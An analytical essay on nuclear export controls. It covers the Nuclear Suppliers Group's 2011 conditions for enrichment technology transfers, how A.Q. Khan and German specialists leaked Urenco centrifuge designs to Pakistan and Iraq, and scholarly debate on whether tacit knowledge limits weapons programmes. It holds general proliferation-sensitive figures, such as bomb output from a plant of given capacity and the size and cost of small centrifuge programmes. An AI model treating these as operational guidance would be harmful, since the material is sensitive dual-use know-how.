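The rules come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975, in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Other governments joined them, and in 1978 the group issued guidelines through the IAEA, which circulates the text but does not write it. The group now includes China, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa and Turkey, but not India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran or North Korea.

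The group has no treaty, secretariat or general budget, and it decides by consensus. Each government promises to apply the guidelines through its own export licences. The group defends this arrangement in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) by citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places the duty to control exports on "each State Party". The promise to follow the guidelines is political, and the group has no formal penalty for breaking it.

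A government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group can veto a change to the group's guidelines, but not another government's sale. In 2001, Russia supplied 57 tons of fuel to India's Tarapur power station, although India did not have safeguards on all its nuclear material, as the guidelines require. Russia invoked an exception for sales essential to the safe operation of a plant. The other governments thought the exception was for imminent radiological disasters, according to Viski (2012), in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, but they could not stop the sale. In contrast, any of the three Urenco governments can veto an export of Urenco's uranium.

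### From restraint to conditions

Until 2011 the guidelines asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and let each supplier decide what that meant. A supplier was supposed to encourage the buyer to accept a multinational plant, and the buyer had to promise not to enrich above 20% without the supplier's consent. In practice suppliers sold almost none of the technology. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, found very few exceptions since 1978, most of them for buyers that already had the technology. Viski knew of no state that had become able to enrich or reprocess by importing the technology openly.

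In February 2004, after the exposure of the Khan network, President George W. Bush asked the group to refuse this equipment to every state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. Nearly all the other governments objected. France proposed setting conditions for buyers instead, and Canada drafted some. The United States accepted this approach in 2008, but wanted suppliers to sell only complete, sealed plants and to help run them if the buyer agreed.

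The 2008 draft combined compulsory conditions with factors that a supplier could weigh, such as stability in the buyer's region and whether the buyer had a convincing reason for wanting the plant. Turkey, which planned to build many reactors, feared that suppliers would refuse it because of its neighbours, even if its own record was good. It told American diplomats that the group should not "victimize" a country in this way. South Korea had agreed with North Korea in 1992 to do without enrichment and reprocessing, but wanted to keep the option of acquiring them later. Canada, the Netherlands and South Africa argued that states meeting the compulsory conditions should not face further tests.

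The group deleted the regional factors, and Turkey dropped its objection. But the final text lets suppliers take into account, "at their national discretion, any relevant factors as may be applicable". Hibbs concluded that the deletion changed nothing in substance. He seems to be right, since the new phrase covers the old factors and any others a supplier chooses, so a supplier can still weigh Turkey's neighbourhood against a sale. Under the guidelines, as recorded in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), suppliers should also consult other governments on sensitive cases so that a sale does not add to "risks of conflict or instability".

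### What a buyer must show

All 46 governments then in the group agreed on the new text at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in June 2011. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) contains the result. Under paragraph 6, suppliers should not authorise a sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer:

- belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it;
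- has no serious breach of safeguards, or unanswered demand for more cooperation, before the IAEA's Board of Governors;
- follows the group's guidelines itself and has reported effective export controls to the UN Security Council;
- has an agreement with the supplier's government that excludes explosive use, keeps safeguards in place permanently and controls any resale;
- promises the supplier an agreed standard of physical protection;
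- accepts IAEA safety standards and the international safety conventions.

Suppliers should be especially cautious if more than one government in the group has recently refused to sell sensitive dual-use goods to organisations in the buyer's country.

Paragraph 6 also deals with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that helps the IAEA look for nuclear work a state has not declared. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, inspectors mostly check the material the state has reported. A state with an Additional Protocol reports more about its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit other places at short notice and take environmental samples. The 2008 draft made the protocol compulsory for buyers, with an exception for regional safeguards systems. South Africa objected because signing a protocol is voluntary. It had concluded its own in 2002 (Pretorius 2013), so it was defending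 a principle rather than its own access to the technology.

Argentina and Brazil were a harder case, because neither had a protocol. They have inspected each other's nuclear sites since the early 1990s through a joint agency, ABACC, which works alongside the IAEA under a four-party agreement of 1991. Brazil considered these inspections sufficient and argued that the protocol placed new burdens on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-armed states neglected their promise to disarm. Hibbs attributed Brazil's refusal to accept the protocol mainly to its defence ministry.

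The compromise depends on the words "pending this". A buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this," apply suitable safeguards with the IAEA, including a regional system that the agency's Board has approved. The Brazilian government announced that the group had recognised the four-party agreement as an alternative to the protocol. Viski thought "pending" meant that Brazil and Argentina would both be expected to sign a protocol eventually.

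Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich also rejected the idea that the two were equivalent, in their paper *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*. (Goorevich chaired the group's consultative body.) ABACC's inspectors check declared material, and the agency's existence gives only indirect reassurance about hidden work. The IAEA could therefore conclude that declared material in Argentina and Brazil had stayed in peaceful use, but not that all material had. The three still thought the exception was reasonable, because both countries could already enrich uranium and years of mutual inspection had raised no problems.

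The text sets no deadline for signing the Additional Protocol, so Brazil can wait indefinitely without breaking it. The exception did little for Brazil as a buyer, since Hibbs expected no supplier to sell the technology to Brazil or Argentina for the foreseeable future. It may have done the most harm to the IAEA's campaign to get every state to sign. Hibbs (2010) had warned in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol* that an exemption would undermine that campaign.

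### What a supplier may hand over

A state that meets the conditions of paragraph 6 is eligible to buy enrichment technology, and paragraph 7 governs what it may receive. The supplier should seek a legally binding promise that neither the plant nor any other plant based on its technology will enrich uranium above 20%. The supplier should also, as far as it can, design the plant to prevent enrichment above that level.

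The supplier should avoid passing on "enabling design and manufacturing technology" for any process that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, which includes centrifuges and diffusion. The buyer should accept the equipment on terms that do not allow it to copy the plant. The supplier may share information the buyer needs for licensing and safe operation, provided this does not reveal the design.

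The rules are looser at first for newer processes. Companies or states may develop one together and share what they learn, but must seal any plant they transfer by the time they deploy a prototype. Under paragraph 7, partners in joint enterprises such as Urenco and its centrifuge maker ETC may also share designs with each other if they agree to do so through their usual procedures. This applies to new enterprises as well as existing ones, so a state that wants the designs has a better chance of getting them as a partner than as a customer. It would still have to meet the conditions of paragraph 6 and persuade the other partners.

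### A request from a state without a plant

Suppose a state called Norvia has three large reactors and no enrichment plant. It has a clean record with the IAEA and an Additional Protocol in force, and it meets the other conditions. It asks a supplier for a centrifuge plant to fuel its reactors, which need about 315,000 SWU a year. A plant of that capacity, fed with natural uranium, could instead make enough HEU for nearly 60 bombs a year.

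Norvia is eligible, but no supplier is obliged to sell to it. The supplier's government may refuse for its own reasons, and must refuse unless it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. If it wants the sale to go ahead, it should first consult the rest of the group about the terms. It should also encourage Norvia to let the supplier or other countries take part in the plant. Both governments should talk to the IAEA before construction starts, so that the layout suits the inspectors.

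| What Norvia asks for | What the supplier may do |
|---|---|
| Enriched uranium for its reactors | Sell it under the ordinary rules on safeguards and peaceful use |
| A working plant with sealed centrifuges | Sell it, if Norvia agrees to terms that prevent copying |
| Safety data and operating instructions | Share what is necessary without revealing the design |
| Rotor drawings and manufacturing methods | Withhold them as far as practicable |
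| Freedom to enrich above 20% | Seek a binding promise not to, and design the plant accordingly |
| A place in a joint project on an unproven process | Share the technology during development, then seal the plants |
| Permission to sell the plant to a neighbour | Require its own consent before any resale |

Norvia would end up with fuel, ownership and experience running a cascade, but without the means to build a second plant. The 20% limit, which follows the boundary between LEU and HEU, gives less protection than it might appear to, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20%. A 5% limit would still have let Norvia make its fuel.

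Norvia could also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty once the plant was running, so the supplier has to obtain permanent safeguards. If the IAEA can no longer inspect, the two governments should arrange other checks, and if Norvia refuses them, it should let the supplier take the equipment back. A government that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to hand over its centrifuges, so the seal would be more useful than Norvia's promise to return them. Norvia could still use the machines it had, but the seal would make it hard to replace them or build more.

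### The right to peaceful technology

Many states outside the group regard these rules as a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV gives every party an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Developing states in the Non-Aligned Movement argue that supplier states cannot add conditions to this. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes three UN General Assembly resolutions containing this criticism, from 2021, 2022 and 2024, each with more support than the last. China, itself a member of the group, proposed all three.

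In reply, the United States has argued that Article IV gives no unconditional right to receive technology, and France has maintained that the right of access covers only non-sensitive items. The suppliers' group adds that most of its participants are also major importers, who give the same assurances as everyone else, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. It also believes that clear conditions make suppliers more willing to trade.

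These replies work well for reactors and fuel but are weaker for enrichment. A low number of refusals proves little about a technology that hardly anyone sells, because a government that expects to be refused has no reason to apply. The sealed-plant rule also restricts newcomers much more than states that already have their own designs or share them through Urenco. But Article IV ties peaceful nuclear energy to the treaty's ban on helping others get nuclear weapons, and a supplier that sold centrifuge designs freely could hardly claim to be honouring that ban. Under the group's text, the special arrangements in paragraph 7 "may not abrogate the rights" of eligible states, which acknowledges the tension but does not resolve it.

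### Sales and programmes beyond the rules

Viski found only one country, India, that had clearly said it wanted to import the technology. The group had exempted India from most of its trade restrictions in 2008, but kept sensitive exports subject to paragraphs 6 and 7. The 2011 text then excluded India, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four months later the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said that the new rules would not prevent France from selling India the technology, though French officials had earlier indicated that their industry would not sell it. A commercial or diplomatic motive for refusing seems to have mattered at least as much as the guidelines.

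The group has kept the rules since then. In May 2026 the Argentine ambassador Francisco Tropepi told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that a review of enrichment technology, which the group endorsed in 2024, had found no need to change the arrangements for new processes (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). The group updated its separate list of dual-use goods in July 2025. The rules may face a harder test in Saudi Arabia, which wants to enrich uranium and has negotiated a nuclear agreement with the United States.

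Export rules can't stop a state from developing its own centrifuges, and they do little to restrain suppliers outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Some negotiators in 2011 thought Iran might respond to the new text by sharing its enrichment technology with another non-aligned state, perhaps Egypt. The European Leadership Network pointed out in 2023 that bringing more exporters into the group would extend the rules but make consensus harder to reach.

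States that wanted the technology for weapons have usually avoided applying for a licence. Instead, according to Viski, they have made false declarations about the final user, bought dual-use parts, recruited foreign scientists, and used smuggling networks. The group's controls on dual-use goods can make some of these methods slower and more expensive. But paragraphs 6 and 7 apply only when a government knows it is being asked to approve a sale. The Khan network, which had prompted Bush's proposal, sold stolen centrifuge technology that neither the Dutch nor the German government had agreed to export.

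## How Urenco's centrifuge designs reached Pakistan and Iraq

Abdul Qadeer Khan learned Urenco's centrifuge designs between 1972 and 1975, while he worked for a Dutch engineering firm. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its first bomb, and Khan later sold the technology to other states. In the late 1980s, a few German specialists sold Iraq a more modern Urenco design. Neither Pakistan nor Iraq had a stake in Urenco, and Urenco's secrecy rules forbade much of this.

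### A translator at Almelo

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied at Delft, joined the Amsterdam firm FDO in 1972. FDO did research for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco, so Khan worked on centrifuges without being a Urenco employee. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), he visited the Almelo plant many times with his employers' consent but without official clearance.

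In late 1974 UCN gave Khan documents on two German machines, the G-1 and G-2, to translate into Dutch. He had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. Nonpro Archive's *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021) summarises a British government file on what else he could see. He spent several days in a part of the Almelo site known as the "brain box", and people saw him in the production area with a writing pad. He could also take documents home, where his wife helped to translate them.

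The British file contains two accounts of Khan's clearance. In one, he was entitled to see only "restricted" papers but received secret ones because of a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch cleared him for secret work without telling the Joint Committee, and a security officer later had to retire because of it. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 6-7 from FCO 96952* (2023) describes correspondence from April 1979, including the criticism that his clearance rested on a stated intention to apply for Dutch citizenship, which he never did.

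On either account, the Dutch broke the consortium's rules. Citizens of countries outside the three partner states could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement. Norman Lamont, a junior British energy minister, told parliament that nobody had asked for that agreement in Khan's case, as Hansard's *HC Deb 18 December 1979* (1979) records.

Another mistake was to assume that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge designs. Vetting for classified work was not meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and officials may not have thought of Pakistan as a risk in the mid-1970s.

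### The missed warnings

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in September 1974 to offer his help, four months after India's nuclear test. If that is right, he had already volunteered when UCN gave him the German papers. The British file gave no grounds to think he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975, but it may have been written without knowledge of the letter.

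Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he kept asking about technical matters unrelated to his work. His colleague Frits Veerman saw secret centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and, according to Bannink, began telling others at work about his suspicions in 1974. Khan also asked staff to photograph drawings for him, and staff were offered trips to Pakistan.

Khan lost his place on the centrifuge project in 1975. That December he went to Pakistan on holiday and stayed. He then wrote to people at Urenco and its contractors, sometimes through intermediaries, to ask for more information. He could still travel to the Netherlands, because the Dutch authorities did not realize how serious the case was until 1979.

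Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said on Dutch radio thirty years later that the Netherlands had twice let Khan go under pressure from the CIA. This is one politician's recollection, but it is another possible explanation for why the surveillance did not lead to an arrest.

The Dutch had a treaty duty to report leaks promptly, but they told their partners only in June 1979. German television had broadcast the story in March, and Britain had asked for a full report in April. Lamont said Britain had received "no satisfactory explanation" for the silence.

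### A prosecution that failed on procedure

A working group of Dutch officials investigated, and the government sent parliament a report in February 1980. As quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the group could not prove that Khan had deliberately kept secret data or passed them to a foreign power, but it thought it likely that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him.

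Parliament did not learn how modern that knowledge was. The officials noted in a secret report in July 1979 that Khan had access to the 4-M, a Dutch centrifuge then under development, but the published version left this out. The radio programme Argos obtained the secret report and revealed the omission in January 2005, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005). Until then, people had generally assumed that Khan took outdated designs.

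Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal inquiry in February 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, because they had no prospect of extraditing Khan. *Kernenergie in Nederland* reports that they also opened preliminary inquiries into FDO and a second firm. In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. The appeal court acquitted him in March 1985 because it was unclear whether he had ever received the summons, so the acquittal did not settle what he had taken. The criminal file later went missing, and the papers released in Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB* include a 2005 inquiry into its disappearance.

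### Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea

According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, Khan is thought to have taken the CNOR, SNOR and G-2 designs, along with know-how from the 4-M. He also knew which European firms made the parts. Tam Dalyell, the Labour MP who questioned Lamont, thought this commercial knowledge was possibly the most important thing he took, because Pakistan had too little industry to make everything itself.

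Pakistan ordered 6,200 steel tubes in Europe, and Khan visited the factory that made them. In December 1977, Pakistan ordered about 20 inverters, which control the power supply to centrifuges, from the British firm Emerson. Bannink writes that Emerson's employees guessed what the inverters were for but expected the Pakistanis to leave them rusting in their crates. Emerson shipped them in August 1978. In November, after a larger order caused alarm, Britain began requiring licences for such exports.

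Dalyell argued that Britain might have stopped the inverters if the Dutch had spoken up in 1975. That seems plausible for the first shipment. But Britain imposed its controls before it was officially told about Khan, so it had learned of Pakistan's purchases some other way.

Pakistan's first two centrifuge types, the P-1 and P-2, came from early Urenco designs, and experts have found that parts of the P-1 resemble those of the 4-M. The Dutch government conceded in 1980 that Pakistan had "gained considerable time".

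Khan then began selling centrifuge technology. According to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Iran's acquisition of P-1 technology began with an offer in 1987. Iraq turned down Khan's approach because it feared a trap, but Libya bought from him. In January 2004, Dutch officials told parliament that the technology had apparently also reached Libya and North Korea, though they did not know how (Los Angeles Times, *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*).

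A few weeks later Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1986 and 1993. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, Pakistan put him under house arrest, which also kept American and IAEA investigators from questioning him. The dates in his confession are hard to believe in Libya's case. Nonpro Archive's *Malaysia Police Report into AQ Khan network* (2004) says the CIA and Britain's MI6 went to the Malaysian police in November 2003. The agencies were investigating B. S. A. Tahir, a Dubai businessman who had allegedly used a company called SCOPE to make parts for Libya's enrichment programme.

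By then the network no longer depended on anyone at Urenco. Pakistan could copy the machines, and its suppliers could sell the parts to others. Libya gave up its programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States, but Iran continued with its own programme.

### German specialists and Iraq

Iraq started its secret centrifuge programme in 1987 and made little progress until it found German help. Bruno Stemmler and Karl Heinz Schaab had worked on centrifuges at MAN, an engineering company that was then the main shareholder in Urenco's German partner, Uranit. According to Bannink, they copied secret drawings of the TC11, then Urenco's most modern centrifuge, at Uranit's office and sold them to Iraq.

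According to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, on exportcontrols.info, Schaab received clearance for secret centrifuge work in 1972 and managed his department's classified files until 1980. He and his associates needed money for themselves or their companies, and Iraq paid well. The Iraqis told Stemmler that they only wanted to make fuel for civil reactors. Stemmler later said in interviews that he had broken no law and that it was a "long distance from design to a practical machine".

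Inspectors entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War but learned the extent of the German help only in 1995. That August, Hussein Kamel, who had controlled Iraq's secret weapons work, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a huge collection of hidden documents. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) reports that outside experts studied the centrifuge drawings and correspondence to establish how much foreign help Iraq had received. In November 1995 investigators also found in Jordan a machine for making centrifuge parts. It had left Switzerland in February 1991, during the war, and never reached Iraq.

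Iraq tested single centrifuges for many months in 1990. Inspectors believed that by early 1991 its team was close to being able to build and run one with confidence. Iraq had not produced a significant amount of enriched uranium by centrifuge. In 1998, the IAEA reported finding no sign that Iraq had made a nuclear weapon, or more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by any method. The agency was still unsure how much outside help Iraq had received.

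A German court convicted Schaab in 1993 of illegally exporting centrifuge rotors, which it treated as a minor offence. When the new evidence appeared, he fled to Brazil and spent 15 months in jail there before Brazil's Supreme Court refused to extradite him. He then returned to Germany voluntarily and pleaded guilty to treason. Most of the documents were unclassified or carried only the lowest classification, so prosecutors had to argue that the collection as a whole was confidential. The court agreed and sentenced him to five years, but it counted each month in the Brazilian jail as three, and he went free. Stemmler had died before the evidence came out.

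### How each leak got past the rules

Iraq and Pakistan both obtained drawings, advice from people who had worked with them, and goods from European firms. The consortium's rules applied differently to each:

| Channel | Pakistan | Iraq | Rule that should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A foreign citizen at a Dutch subcontractor | German specialists who had passed vetting | Joint Committee consent for foreign citizens, which did not apply to the Germans |
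| Documents | Papers seen at Almelo and taken home | Drawings copied at Uranit's office | Minimum standards for protecting classified material |
| Suppliers | Tubes and inverters from European firms | Parts and machinery from European firms | National export controls, since the consortium's rules did not cover ordinary industrial goods |

The first leak was possible because the Dutch did not follow the rules. If they had asked the Joint Committee about Khan, Britain or West Germany could have refused. Schaab's case was harder to prevent, because his government had cleared him properly and he later abused what he knew.

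Export controls were weak in both cases. Lamont explained that British firms could legally sell general-purpose goods that needed no licence, whatever the buyer meant to do with them. German controls in the late 1980s were so lax that lying to the authorities was easy. The lawyer who defended Schaab also represented the owner of H&H Metalform, which had sold machinery to Iraq. In *German companies deliveries to areas of tension*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, he wrote that the German firms had saved Iraq research and development costs.

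### Whether a national programme would have leaked less

Khan's translation job existed because the partnership planned to build a German machine at Almelo, and Dutch staff needed the documents in their own language. A purely Dutch programme would not have had the German G-1 and G-2 papers. The security of West Germany's secrets therefore depended on the vetting at a firm in Amsterdam.

Dividing responsibility between three governments also made it easier to hide the leak, because the Joint Committee depended on the Dutch to report it.

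But most of what went wrong could have happened in one country. FDO was a Dutch subcontractor with Dutch clearances, and it would probably have hired Khan for a national programme too. He would still have had access to the Dutch designs, including the 4-M. The Iraqi leak was almost entirely German, including the company, its staff and the export controls. The partnership also gave two other governments a say over foreign staff and a reason to press for an investigation, which a national programme would not have done.

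Dalyell compared Khan with the spies who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Those cases don't settle the question either, because Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were Americans spying on an American programme, while Klaus Fuchs joined it as a member of the British team.

Khan's case shows that a leak from one partner can expose the secrets of all of them, but two known cases are too few to show that multinational programmes leak more often than national ones. Contractors were a weak point in both cases, and a national industry would have needed them too.

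### What the governments changed

The Joint Committee first asked Urenco to report on how the partner countries handled classified material. The committee's own security working group objected that checking on governments was its job, not the company's, according to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023). In September 1979 the committee concluded that its security rules were adequate in principle but that the partners had to apply them more thoroughly. It tightened monitoring and required regular reports from each country's security authorities.

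In early 1979, Britain extended its export controls to inverter parts and equipment for making centrifuge components, and some other supplier states followed. British officials also wanted the Zangger Committee, a group of supplier governments, to interpret the centrifuge entry on its export list more broadly. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 34-35 from FCO 96_1386* (2023) describes their plan to win over interested countries before raising the proposal at a meeting.

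The 1979 reforms were a reasonable response to Khan, since what he did was already against the rules. But they did little about trusted insiders, and within about ten years Iraq had the TC11 drawings.

Hibbs and Rengifo report that since at least the mid-1990s the three countries have shared a system for protecting data, backed by their counterintelligence and police services. The centrifuge designs later moved to ETC, and a security working group now oversees how the company protects them. ETC's customers run sealed plants, so a translator at an enrichment plant today should have no design documents to translate. As exceptions, nuclear regulators and the people who assemble the machines receive limited parts of the classified information.

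These changes reduced the number of places that hold the designs, but people who know the designs still leave. According to Bannink, ETC announced in October 2012 that it would cut about 1,400 of its 2,000 jobs. The men who sold the TC11 to Iraq were also former employees, and they were short of money.

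## How far sensitive technology depends on skilled people

Khan took centrifuge drawings to Pakistan, along with three years' experience of working among the people who developed the machines. If the drawings mattered more, a shared plant can protect its technology by locking up documents. But if his experience did, a leaked document is less dangerous than it looks, and security should focus mainly on staff.

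Scholars call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. People learn it by doing and by working with experienced colleagues, and find it hard to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can pass on in documents or computer files.

### Copying the first atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi made the best-known case that weapons depend on tacit knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research from 1995, they argued that the world could in effect uninvent nuclear weapons. If the designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original invention.

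Physicists expected the design work for the atomic bomb to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

The Soviet Union tried to copy the American bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the project's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for the design centre and had to explain why he wanted so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and his staff had to repeat the American calculations and experiments.

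Britain took five years to copy the American bomb, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and could write a manual from memory. Planners in 1944 had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons.

These comparisons are less decisive than they look. Every country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium while it designed the bomb, so the dates don't show how long the design alone took. MacKenzie concedes this, and also that the American designers he and Spinardi interviewed had a reason to stress human judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. The first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that the skill exists only in the original laboratory.

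The Soviet, French and Chinese programmes also succeeded without much personal contact with an earlier weapons team. Rebuilding the skill at home took years and required large staffs. Later teams knew that a bomb was possible, so they could concentrate on one method, whereas the Americans had pursued several. Explicit knowledge evidently saves some time, as Acheson's committee had expected in 1946.

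### Why stolen designs did not save more time

Later bomb projects have been slower than the early ones, although much more information is now public. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that all seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, six had failed when he wrote, Iran's case was open, and three had succeeded, taking about 17 years on average.

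Hymans, a political scientist, blames management. He argues that scientists work well when their superiors respect their professional judgement, but that many later projects were under rulers who tried to get results by threats. In 1987 Hussein Kamel asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team head privately thought it would take two years but said one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. Libya bought everything Khan's network offered, and inspectors later found much of it still in crates.

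Hymans found in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the states that failed were on average considerably richer at the start than those that succeeded, so lack of money does not explain the failures. China was poor and in political turmoil, but the general in charge of its project put expertise ahead of political loyalty, and China tested a bomb after nine years. Hymans also argues that export controls do not explain the slowdown in weapons projects, because they were weak until the 1990s and the slowdown began earlier.

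Biological weapons programmes offer similar evidence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied the American and Soviet programmes and smaller ones, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that information and trained people were not enough without suitable organisation and management. Secrecy added to the difficulty because people in a covert programme cannot freely share what they learn.

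Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's theft of centrifuge plans slowed Pakistan down. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not include the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan abandoned work on a simpler centrifuge to follow them. Montgomery cites an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two for simple centrifuges that countries developed themselves.

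The Dutch government had concluded in 1980 that Pakistan gained considerable time. Both judgements depend on a guess about what Pakistan would have done without Khan, but some dates help:

| Event | Date | Time since Khan left the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Khan leaves for Pakistan | December 1975 | |
| First enrichment by centrifuge | April 1978 | Under two and a half years |
| Enrichment to 90% | Early 1983 | About seven years |
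| Weapon ready to test | December 1984 | Nine years |

The last three dates are Khan's own, from a television interview reported in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009), and he had every reason to make himself look quick. Even by his dates, Pakistan first enriched uranium no sooner than Kemp's average for a simple home-made machine, so it is hard to see a large head start from the theft. The theft probably did give Pakistan a more ambitious centrifuge than it would have designed itself. The Carnegie Endowment records that Khan also left with contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

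Iran also received foreign blueprints and parts, and by early 2003 its secret programme had been running for more than 15 years, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. North Korea did better. Montgomery reports that it chose Pakistan's superior second design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009.

### Kemp's centrifuge programmes

The evidence so far suggests that sensitive technology is hard to copy. However, Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-type gas centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

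Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered the history of 21 national programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Accounts of his results differ slightly, but both give a share of about two thirds. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

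The teams were often small. Australia's programme began with two people and had three to six researchers in its first three years. Brazil's had ten to twenty early on. According to an extract in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), a plant that could supply one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, and would have cost perhaps $20 million in 2014.

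American officials had worried about this long before. In a declassified report from the early 1960s, Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult to build", although the builders would have to solve complex technical problems (National Security Archive, 2012).

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit trade, argues instead that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea bought what they needed abroad because they could not make centrifuges by themselves. They did make these purchases, but the purchases don't prove that they had no alternative. Pakistan, for example, was considering a simpler machine before it adopted Khan's plans. Libya, which left crates of equipment unopened, is a better example of a country that could not make centrifuges by itself.

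A more serious problem is that Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries. Their success is weak evidence of what a state without one could do. Kemp answers that the basic centrifuge has stayed the same for half a century while industry has improved almost everywhere. This is plausible for machine tools and materials but less so for management, and Kemp himself told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research programme. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose institutions had held them back.

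Kemp and Hymans therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that a badly run state can fail even with good equipment. Kemp expects this kind of failure to stop only a small subset of future programmes, whereas Hymans thinks it is typical of the states most likely to seek a bomb. They differ partly because Hymans studied whole bomb projects and Kemp studied centrifuges. A country can master centrifuges without ever trying to build a bomb, as most of Kemp's countries did.

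The phrase "without foreign help" needs qualifying, because the simple centrifuge originally came west with Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on it in Soviet captivity and left the Soviet Union in 1956. He then joined the German firm Degussa and continued to improve the design, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. In 1960 he described his work at the University of Virginia in a report that became publicly available. The report put part of his skill on paper, so later teams could start from it without meeting him.

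### Simple machines and competitive ones

Separating the machines by quality resolves most of the remaining disagreement. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Urenco's early centrifuges each produced 1 SWU a year or less, while its machines in 2004 each produced nearly 100. Fuelling one large reactor would take at least 105,000 of the early machines, or little more than 1,000 of the later ones.

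A government that wants cheap reactor fuel gets little from a 1960s centrifuge, because it would have to build and maintain a huge number of them and would still pay more than Urenco's customers. A government that wants a bomb needs far less separative work and does not much care about the price. The basic machine is good enough for making a bomb, while commercially competitive machines take decades of experience to develop. Brazil's programme shows some of the difference in effort. It started with ten or twenty people, eventually grew to between 100 and 150, and had cost about $250 million by 2005.

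France's decision to buy sealed machines makes sense if centrifuge technology depends heavily on skilled people. Presumably France could have built a centrifuge itself, but could not quickly have built one as good as Urenco's.

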